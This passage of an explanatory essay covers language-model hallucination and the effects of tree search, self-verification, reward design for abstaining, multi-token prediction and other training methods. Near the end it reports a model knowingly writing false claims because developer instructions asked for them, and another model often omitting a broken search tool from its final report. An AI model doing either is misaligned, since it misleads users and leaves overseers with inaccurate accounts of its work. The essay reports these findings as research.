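The tree search also came first on all six sets with the other model, Qwen2 7B. But for Llama, about two-thirds of the improvement over direct answers came from choosing among 20 finished answers. The rest may come from rating more answers rather than from looking ahead one sentence at a time, because the tree search could generate and rate up to 1,000 completed answers per question. A fairer test would let the evaluator choose the best of 1,000 independent answers.

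Even so, Llama answered fewer than 10% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The improvement was much larger on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, so a model may have both the popular myth and the truth available.

GPT-4 may also have contributed knowledge that the smaller models lacked. To test whether the smaller models could manage without GPT-4, the researchers trained each one to rate its own answers, using GPT-4's ratings as examples. Llama then scored 42.6% on HaluEval-QA, or 46.2% if it wrote a critique before each rating, compared with 45.4% when GPT-4 did the rating. Small models can learn to rate their own answers well enough to guide a search, at least on the kinds of question they were trained on.

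The search took an average of 53.3 seconds per question. When the program searched only where a hallucination seemed very likely, the average fell to 25.4 seconds, but accuracy also fell, from 42.6% to 37.6%.

An earlier method, *KCTS* (2023), searched token by token and used a detector to estimate whether the text was departing from a supplied passage. It improved dialogue and summaries. Searching over only the first few tokens also helped, which supports the idea that early tokens matter most. However, the researchers supplied the correct source passages, so the method did not have to find the facts. Each simulation added one pass through the model and one through the detector for every token.

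Newer tree-search methods have tried to give the evaluator better evidence. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses tree search for image descriptions because a token that seems acceptable now may lead to a hallucination later. It checks whether every object in a completed description is on a list of the objects in the image. This check is reliable, but an ordinary user's photograph doesn't come with such a list. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) instead lets the search fetch more documents when a partial answer looks uncertain, and guides the search by testing whether the documents support the answer.

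### How good the evaluator has to be

The main objection to all these methods is that a search can only be as good as its evaluator. Suppose that 5 out of 100 candidate answers are right, and an evaluator classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones correctly. On average it approves 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the approved answers are wrong. Generating more candidates also makes it more likely that the evaluator will rate a wrong answer highly.

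Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured this effect on database queries and school mathematics. They simulated evaluators of different accuracy by reversing some of the correct scores. Tree search did worse than choosing among a few finished answers when the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, and did better only when accuracy reached about 90%. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

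Real models often fell short of that. GPT-4 Turbo correctly told right programs from wrong ones about 76% of the time on the two sets of database queries. On the mathematics problems it reached 93.8%, but CodeLlama-13B, the model that wrote the programs, reached only 62.2%. Chen and colleagues found that tree search brought negligible gains when real models served as evaluators.

GPT-4 could also make its own results worse by checking them. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had it solve problems, judge its solutions and try again for up to 15 rounds. The problems included graph colouring, planning and the same 100 Games of 24 that Yao and colleagues had used. Performance fell on nearly all of them, largely because GPT-4 often rejected correct solutions. Performance rose substantially when a reliable program checked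 the solutions instead. Most of this improvement remained when GPT-4 received only the original question again, with no feedback, so the benefit came mainly from repeated attempts and a reliable check.

Tree of thoughts succeeded even though GPT-4 also judged its own work there. The search used GPT-4's ratings to choose which five partial solutions to keep, so one bad rating often did no harm. Stechly and colleagues instead used its verdict to decide whether to stop, so a single mistake could discard a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

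In the Game of 24, proposing good steps mattered more than judging them. Yao and colleagues' success rate fell from 74% to 64% when GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's proposals, and to 31% when GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise concludes that larger models excel at generating steps rather than judging them. A model can try sums to judge whether the three remaining numbers can make 24, but it has no similar way to test a remembered date, so it will probably approve a false date that it believes.

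### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Self-consistency voting selects an answer without a separate evaluator. The model writes several independent chains of thought, and a program returns the most common final answer. This works if the wrong answers differ enough from one another that the correct answer gets the most votes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that voting raised that model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 79.8% to 86.7%.

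On factual questions, voting reduced false answers mostly by leading models to decline. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* compared single answers with votes among 15 answers. With voting, GPT-5-mini's false answers fell by about 8 percentage points, but its right answers rose by only about 1 point on SimpleQA. When voting removed a false answer on SimpleQA, the result was no answer in 73.9% of cases for GPT-5-mini and 96.7% for Qwen3-8B. If a model guesses a different birthday each time, the guesses split the vote, and "I don't know" can win even though the model never finds the date.

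Voting cannot remove an error that every sample repeats. To find such errors, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 15 more times after a wrong answer, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing (*Too Consistent to Detect*). Compared with smaller models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

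Methods that look for disagreement between samples failed on the repeated errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, such a method identified the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time if the model's errors varied, but only 36% to 54% if they repeated. Random guessing would score 50%.

A second model can catch some of these errors. Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B repeated that error on only 9.6% of them. Tan and colleagues found that adding evidence from another model's internal states improved detection of repeated errors in every combination of model and dataset they tested.

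In the snowballing test, random sampling barely reduced GPT-4's errors, so voting among direct answers would have kept most of them, but reasoning before answering removed nearly all of them. Lookahead can correct an error that appears in every sample when the cause is answering too early. When the cause is a falsehood the model has stored, more samples and more reasoning will tend to repeat the error.

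If the model never learned the fact at all, there is a mathematical limit on what any of these methods can do. Let $I$ be the amount of information about the right answer in the model's weights, measured in natural-log units, and let $m$ be the number of equally likely answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* proves that for any method that only questions the model and processes its replies,

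$$P(\text{no right answer})\ge 1-\frac{I+\ln 2}{\ln m}$$

For a birthday the model never saw, $I$ is zero and $m$ is 365. The model then has at least an 88% chance of failing to give the right date, whether it uses voting, tree search or self-checking, but it can still decline to answer.

This limit no longer applies when the model can search. The same study gave GPT-5-mini research questions with hard-to-find answers. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its share of correct answers from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its share of false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its share of false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

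## Trials of reinforcement learning over multi-step reasoning

Unlike tree search and self-checking, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, making the model more likely to write text that leads to a good result. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such models learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes".

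Reinforcement learning over multi-step reasoning should give a model more lookahead, because it favours openings that tend to lead to right answers and gives the model practice at abandoning openings that don't. If a lack of lookahead is a major cause of hallucination, reasoning models should hallucinate less. Some do, but others hallucinate more than the models they were trained from.

### From the final answer back to the first token

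The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result. The model writes several complete solutions to each problem, and the checker gives each solution a reward $R$, often 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, the training program then compares every solution with the rest of its group:

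$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of solutions and $A_i$ is the advantage of solution $i$. The program adjusts the weights to make every token in a solution more probable if the solution's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. It also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalises drift from the original model.

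Suppose a model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

Suppose that four of the eight solutions state an answer immediately, and all four are wrong. The other four begin by setting out the problem, and two of them are right. The average advantage is −0.58 for answering immediately and +0.58 for setting out the problem. The update therefore makes the model less likely to answer immediately, even though the checker scored only the final answers.

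With a large group and an accurate checker, the average advantage of solutions that begin with token $a$ after the prompt $s$ is

$$\frac{C(s\oplus a)-C(s)}{\sqrt{C(s)\,(1-C(s))}}$$

where $C$ is the completion value. The training thus favours openings with an above-average completion value. This is lookahead in the probabilities, because the trained model can pick a good opening without trying out any continuations.

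Teacher forcing gives the model a correct next token at every position, while reinforcement learning gives it one number for a whole solution. But in reinforcement learning the model trains on text it has generated itself, so if it tends to write "Mos" when the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, it would learn from the outcome that this is a poor way to begin.

A single number is a crude signal, though. If a solution has nine sound steps and one fatal mistake, all ten steps become less probable. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. On a path-star graph with ten branches, a model that picked branches at random would find no correct path in 43% of groups of eight.

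Even when such a model guessed the right branch, the reward would not teach it to work backwards from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 large to write only the first node, and it still guessed at random. A reward for the right branch carries no more information than that training did. Reinforcement learning should help more if the model can write out the backward path before it answers, because the reward then strengthens a method that also works on other graphs.

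### Trained backtracking

A reasoning model can't delete a token, but it can write "Wait, that's wrong" and continue from a better step. If a model does this occasionally, reinforcement learning can make it do so regularly. A solution that starts badly but recovers and reaches the right answer gets a positive advantage. Because the reward covers the whole solution, both the mistake and the correction become more probable.

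The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek described in its 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek rewarded it for right answers in the required format and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. During training, its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model by teacher forcing on some examples of long reasoning, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

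A written correction leaves the mistake in the context, where it can still influence later tokens. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, tried deleting the mistake instead. Their program divides a solution into segments and measures the model's uncertainty about the tokens in each, giving extra weight to sudden jumps and peaks. If a segment's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on the other solutions in the group, the program deletes the segment and has the model try again from the same point. The threshold rises with every attempt, and after a fixed number of attempts the program keeps whatever the model has written.

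They trained two Qwen3 models on 51,000 mathematics problems. For the model with 8 billion parameters, these are the average scores over 32 attempts at each problem in the AIME, an American competition for school students:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.9% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| GRPO | 51.9% | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| With erasure | 57.5% | 44.8% | 51.3% |

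Wang and colleagues blame weak reasoning on the "autoregressive curse", meaning that a model cannot undo an early error. But most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which does not erase tokens. Erasure added about 5 or 6 percentage points, and some of that may have come from the extra attempts. On the 2024 and 2026 problems, erasure did not increase the share solved at least once in 32 attempts, so there it seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

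The experiment tested mathematics rather than hallucination. The method also uses the model's own uncertainty to find faulty steps, so it would probably keep a false date the model wrote confidently.

### Factual accuracy before and after training

In 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA than the company's earlier model, while OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, examined whether differences in training could explain these opposite results. They compared reasoning models with related non-reasoning models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of 17,944 questions, without letting any model look up information.

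The models fell into three groups. Some had learned from examples of long reasoning and then from reinforcement learning. Others had only the reinforcement learning. The distilled models had only the examples, which a stronger reasoning model had written. This is a selection of the results, as percentages of right answers:

| Model without reasoning → reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
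|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Examples, then reinforcement | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | Examples, then reinforcement | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
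| Llama 3.1 8B → distilled version | Examples only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → distilled version | Examples only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with the full training improved on both tests. The models with only reinforcement learning mostly got worse, and every distilled model had a lower average across the two tests. Yao, Liu and colleagues conclude that incomplete training causes hallucinations.

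But they measured only accuracy, which can fall because a model makes more false statements, declines more often or fails to give a usable answer. They report that models trained only by reinforcement learning tended to get stuck in loops or give answers that did not match their own reasoning, so some of the large drop for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero may reflect these failures rather than invented facts. The groups also differed in their developers and training data, and the comparison models included both base models and finished assistants.

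The Qwen3-32B comparison is better controlled because it used the same weights with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on SimpleQA. The net gain equals about a tenth of the TriviaQA questions the model missed without reasoning, but only about a hundredth of the SimpleQA questions it missed.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion after testing some of the same models. It compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and several small models with their distilled versions. The models trained on reasoning hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks. The two studies used different tests, and their results for DeepSeek do not necessarily conflict, because a model that declines to answer less often can give more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

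The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes the effect of the full training as still debated. It cites a study by Li and Ng in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even after training on examples.

A different kind of experiment varied the reasoning and kept the rest of the training the same. For *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools, with the same data, reward and settings. One copy had to reason before it called a tool, and the other called tools directly. The researchers then gave both copies requests for which they had no suitable tool, and counted how often they called one anyway:

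| Training | No tool available | Only irrelevant tools available |
|---|---|---|
| Calls tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Reasons first | 90.2% | 100.0% |

The copy with more opportunity to think before acting hallucinated more, which is the opposite of what the lookahead explanation predicts. The researchers attribute the difference to the reasoning step. However, the copy that reasoned also earned more reward in training (0.45 compared with 0.28), so it may simply have learned more thoroughly to call tools. Calling an unsuitable tool is also quite different from making a false statement about a senator.

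### The loss of "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning may increase hallucinations because right-or-wrong rewards, like right-or-wrong tests, give no credit for declining to answer. In the group of eight with two right solutions, "I don't know" would have an advantage of −0.58 and become less probable. Declining never scores above the group's average, so the reward never makes it more probable.

This is especially harmful when a question has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) built a set of mathematics problems with missing or ambiguous information. For example, a model might have to work out how many apples Anna has left after giving away three, without being told how many she had. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models refused such problems by more than 80%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable,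 the models largely kept the ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems.

Anna's problem needs very little lookahead. A model can detect that a number is missing before it writes anything, and a model that reasons first has many chances to detect this before it answers. Shi and colleagues restored refusals by changing the training problems, while the models still generated text from left to right.

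### Rewards for admitting ignorance and for sound steps

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers' tests reward guessing, but their evidence was indirect. Other researchers have since tested the idea by changing the reward during training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight replies contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". These are the advantages with and without the penalty:

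| Reply | Number in the group | Wrong answers score 0 | Wrong answers score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1.73 | +1.60 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | −0.58 | +0.44 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

In this group, the penalty changes the advantage of declining from negative to positive. If the group instead had five right answers and two wrong ones, declining would have an advantage of −0.44, because answering earns a higher average reward than declining when the model is right more often than wrong. In the *TruthRL* experiments, models trained without the penalty soon almost stopped declining, while those trained with it still declined a meaningful share of the time.

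A fixed penalty can also make a model decline too often. *KARL* (2026) found that models may start declining so often early in training that they never recover. On a hard question, a group of eight replies might contain seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". Declining then has an advantage of +2.65, and the model will probably decline more often in the next group. Once all eight replies decline, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so the model gets no further signal to try an answer.

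Lowering the reward for declining does not help in these groups. If declining scores −0.9 and a wrong answer −1, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the small gap to the same advantages of +2.65 and −0.38. *KARL* therefore replaces the fixed reward with one that accounts for the limits of the model's knowledge.

*TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user sets the reward for declining to answer. The user chooses a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and declining scores $2t-1$. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of $2c-1$. The model then scores best by declining whenever $c$ is below $t$, so a user who sets $t$ to 0.9 is asking for answers only when the model is at least 90% sure. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate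 rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

These experiments support the claim that the reward affects how often a model guesses. They don't show that declining replaces only false answers, since a model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered correctly.

Researchers have also tried rewarding factual precision within the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* examined wrong answers by hand and found that most came from incorrect steps in the chain of thought. The paper suggests that this may happen because ordinary training scores only the final answer, so a false step goes unpenalized if the answer is right. Its remedy adds a reward for the factual accuracy of each step. This requires a way to check individual claims, which is harder to supply than a list of right answers.

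### Hallucination rates of released models

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, drew wide attention to hallucination in reasoning models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 16% and an accuracy of 47% for o1, 33% and 59% for o3, and 48% and 36% for o4-mini. If both measures are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no answer to about 37% of them and o3 to only about 8%. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims and more incorrect ones.

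All three models reason before answering, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of reasoning itself. It also doesn't show that more lookahead caused more hallucinations, because o3 and o1 differ in their training as a whole. The smaller o4-mini probably also had less knowledge.

Tests from 2026 show the same trade-off between answering and declining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results on the public questions in *AA-Omniscience*, without web search. The model declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones was 57 percentage points, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

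Artificial Analysis, which runs *AA-Omniscience*, tested Claude Fable 5.1. This model has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but more safeguards. It answered 67% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model at the time. That was 43 percentage points more than it answered wrongly, so about 24% of its answers were wrong and about 9% of the questions did not get a full answer. Anthropic's figure of 57 may be higher because it used only the public questions, or because Fable's safeguards pass some requests to another model.

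Fable 5.1's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was roughly 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that did not reason before answering, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It also writes one token at a time, so a model can reach a low rate without reasoning or a different way of generating text, just by declining to answer.

When Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!* reported that it ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations. This is possible because the hallucination rate leaves out right answers. That month, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four can reason before answering, so the ability to reason does not by itself determine how often a model guesses.

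A model can also do well by often declining to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of factual questions in several languages. The model answered 12.1% wrongly, the lowest share of the models compared, and was unsure about 55.2%, which leaves about a third that it got right.

Changing how much the same model reasons gives better evidence than comparing different models. On *AA-Omniscience*, extra reasoning made almost no difference to two models already set to reason heavily. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its high reasoning setting and 43 at an even higher one, and Fable 5.1 answered 66% of questions correctly at its second-highest setting and 67% at its highest. These comparisons don't include the models with reasoning switched off, and going from no reasoning to some may matter more than adding further reasoning.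 When researchers switched reasoning on in GPT-5, right answers on SimpleQA roughly doubled and wrong ones fell.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors, especially at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the improvement. The comparison may favour Astra, because OpenAI chose the conversations for older models' errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use.

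In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test by removing easy and public questions, adding new ones and correcting others. The hallucination rates of 4% and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 models come from the revised test, so they can't show how much these models improved on those of June or September.

Even when compared on the same version of the test, the models differ in size, stored facts and how their developers rewarded guessing. A reasoning model's low hallucination rate could come from any of these differences or from lookahead.

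### Answers to work out and facts to remember

Reinforcement learning works well when the model can derive the answer. A model usually needs a sound method to reach the right result in a long calculation, so rewarding the result strengthens that method for other problems. The chain of thought also lets the model test a step before relying on it.

If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday it has never seen and guesses at random, a group of eight replies has about a 2.2% chance of including the right date. In every other group, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. When one guess is right, it has an advantage of +2.65, and any other reply, including "I don't know", has −0.38. The update teaches the model that date, but it also reinforces guessing.

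Many questions need both knowledge and reasoning. To say which of two composers was born first, a model has to recall two dates and compare them. Reasoning lets it write down the dates before it names a composer, instead of picking a name and then finding dates to fit. If it never learned one of the dates, it still has to guess, however long it reasons. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can also help a model retrieve a fact that it has stored but can't recall immediately.

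More reasoning can do harm when the model lacks the fact it needs. Yao, Liu and colleagues describe "flaw repetition", in which a model appears to backtrack and try other lines of thought but repeats the same mistaken idea in different words. They found it more often in models trained only by reinforcement learning or only on examples. In these models, the probability of an answer was also a poor guide to whether it was right, and probes could recover less information about uncertainty from the hidden states. A model that has lost this information has less basis for choosing whether to decline to answer.

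A model can also work out that a claim is false and write it anyway. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 received developer instructions to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model recognised in its chain of thought that the claims were false, but often complied because it judged that the request would do little harm. It had recognised this before it began its reply, so a lack of lookahead can't explain these falsehoods.

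With web search, a model has to find and read information rather than recall it, and reasoning is useful again, as it was for GPT-5-mini. A low error rate with search therefore does not measure what the model knows or how well it plans its sentences.

OpenAI also tested the models on tasks that needed a search while the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem out of its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Both models had ample room to detect the broken tool before answering, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them to report it.

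## Training models to predict further ahead or in another order

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict one token at a time. Some researchers have changed that earlier training by having models predict more of the text at once or write it in another order. These methods have made small models much better at planning puzzles. Far fewer experiments have counted false statements, and most of those experiments tested diffusion language models, which usually did worse than autoregressive models of similar size.

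### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict the next $k$ tokens from every position. It has one main network and a separate output layer, or head, for each distance. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* gives the loss for a text of $T$ tokens as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_{\le t})$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to position $t$, and $p_m$ is the prediction of the head for the token $m$ places ahead. Setting $k=1$ gives ordinary next-token training.

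An ordinary model can learn to write the 1 in the path-star graph whose answer is 7, 8, 1, 6 by finding the edge that leaves 8. The second head can't use that shortcut because it has to predict the 1 when the model has read only as far as 7. Teacherless training similarly removes the shortcut, but for the whole path at once.

The researchers used only the first head to generate answers, so any improvement came from the training. With 500,000 training examples, a model with 16 million parameters solved every test graph with two branches of five nodes, even when $k$ was 2. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50%. The researchers also tried graphs that fork at every node, where the previous node doesn't reveal the next one. Next-token training began to work on these graphs, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so removing the shortcut can't be its only benefit.

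They also tested two puzzles that the models had to solve before writing their first token. Countdown is a general version of the Game of 24, and the logic puzzles ask for true or false values that satisfy a formula. These are the percentages solved:

| Tokens predicted from each position | Countdown | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
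| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

To explain the improvement, *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* analyses a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. The second output head must predict the last node, which is already in the prompt, and this trains the first layer to attend to that node. The second layer can then find the middle node, whose edge leads to the last one, in one lookup, so the model learns to work backwards from the goal. In next-token training, the learning signals for the two layers are mixed, and the simplified model did not learn this method. An ordinary eight-layer transformer trained with multi-token prediction showed the same attention pattern on larger graphs.

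Developers of large released models use multi-token prediction to improve the model during training and to speed up text generation afterwards. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek says it used the method to improve performance and suggests that it may also help the model plan ahead. After training, V3's extra module can speed up generation by drafting one token beyond the next, which the main model then checks. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the main model accepts 80% to 90% of these drafts, making generation 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek kept the method unchanged for its next model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that drafting three tokens at a time with another large model does not change the quality of the output.

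The main model checks every draft, so drafting can't make the text more truthful. Any effect on hallucination would have to come from the training, and V3's module trains the model to predict only one token further than usual. One extra token might help the model choose "an" before "accountant", but it is far too little to check whether a suitable senator exists before writing "Yes".

The original experiments on multi-token prediction offer only indirect evidence about factual accuracy. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over eight benchmarks, two of which consist of factual questions. Models trained to predict the next two tokens had the same average as those trained to predict one, and models trained to predict four had a slightly lower average.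 These averages could hide a benefit on the factual questions, but it is unlikely to be large.

### Summaries of the text to come

Adding a head for every future token becomes impractical over long distances. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, instead trained a single extra head to predict a summary of the later text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(A(x_{\le t}),\,a_t\big)\big]$$

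Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $a_t$ is the summary, $A(x_{\le t})$ is the model's prediction of it from the text so far, and $\ell$ measures the error. The simpler summary lists which tokens appear later, ignoring their order. The other is the hidden state of a second language model that processes the text backwards.

When the summary is a list, a model at the centre of a path-star graph must predict every later node on the right branch. Small models trained this way solved every two-branch graph at path lengths of six and eight. Multi-token prediction with one extra head failed on these graphs, and with four extra heads it still failed on the longer paths.

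A list helps less when much of the later text is irrelevant to the next token. In one task, the list no longer sped up learning when there were more than six unrelated groups of symbols. The backward model's summaries still sped it up, probably because that model's hidden state mostly keeps information that helps predict the preceding token.

Mahajan and colleagues then used the backward summaries to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They compared it with models trained on the same data in other ways:

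| Test | Next token | Multi-token | Future summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easier questions | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| School science, harder questions | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

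For mathematics and programming, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. The gains were smaller in models with 3 billion parameters. The largest gain was 2.6 percentage points on GSM8K, and the score on the harder science questions fell slightly.

The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the backward model is as large as the main one and trains for as long. The experiments gave every method the same data but not the same computation, so using the extra computation in another way might have helped as much. Mahajan and colleagues consider the extra computation reasonable because new training text is running out faster than computing power.

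These tests don't measure whether the model invents fewer facts. The science questions require some knowledge, but they are multiple-choice, so the model never has to start a statement it may be unable to finish truthfully.

### Latent lookahead

Models trained with future summaries write in the ordinary way, because developers discard the extra head after training. In latent lookahead, the method that Noci and colleagues illustrated with a Sudoku, the model also looks ahead while it writes. At a chosen position, it feeds its last hidden state back in as if it were the next input, and repeats this for $\tau$ steps before choosing a token. The training adds this term to the next-token loss:

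$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=-\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\log p\big(x_{i+j}\mid x_{\le i},\,z_{i,1},\dots,z_{i,\tau}\big)$$

$S$ is the set of chosen positions, and $z_{i,j}$ is the hidden step that predicts the token $j$ places ahead. Information flows between the hidden steps in both directions, so working out a later cell of a Sudoku can change the prediction for the first cell.

Noci and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on four kinds of puzzle. For comparison, they gave another model the same number of meaningless "pause" tokens, which add computation without training the model to predict ahead.

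| Puzzle | Next-token training | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Which of two nodes can be reached | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7×7 maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80% of the small Sudokus, while latent lookahead with a similar amount of computation solved 89%. Another model kept the hidden steps, but only the last of them was trained on a future token. It also beat ordinary training, though by less than latent lookahead did. Some of the improvement therefore comes from extra computation, and some from training the model to predict ahead.

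The hidden steps have to run one after another. The model used 70 of them for 9×9 Sudokus, so each training update needed about 70 successive passes through the network.

The method did little for models already pretrained on ordinary text. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 improved from 38.0% to 39.0% on GSM8K with four hidden steps, but scored 37.9% with six. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model gained at most 0.7 points on the same test and did no better at Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining may already have taught these models some lookahead. Their tests covered puzzles, mathematics and logical reasoning, so the effect on factual errors is unknown.

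### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model doesn't have to write from left to right. During training, a program hides a random share $t$ of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the tokens that remain visible:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p(x_i\mid x_{\text{visible}})\Big]$$

The model starts an answer with every position masked and fills it in over many passes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, describe the usual procedure for one pass:

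1. Predict a token for every masked position at once.
2. Keep the predictions with the highest confidence.
3. Mask the others again, so that the next pass can change them.

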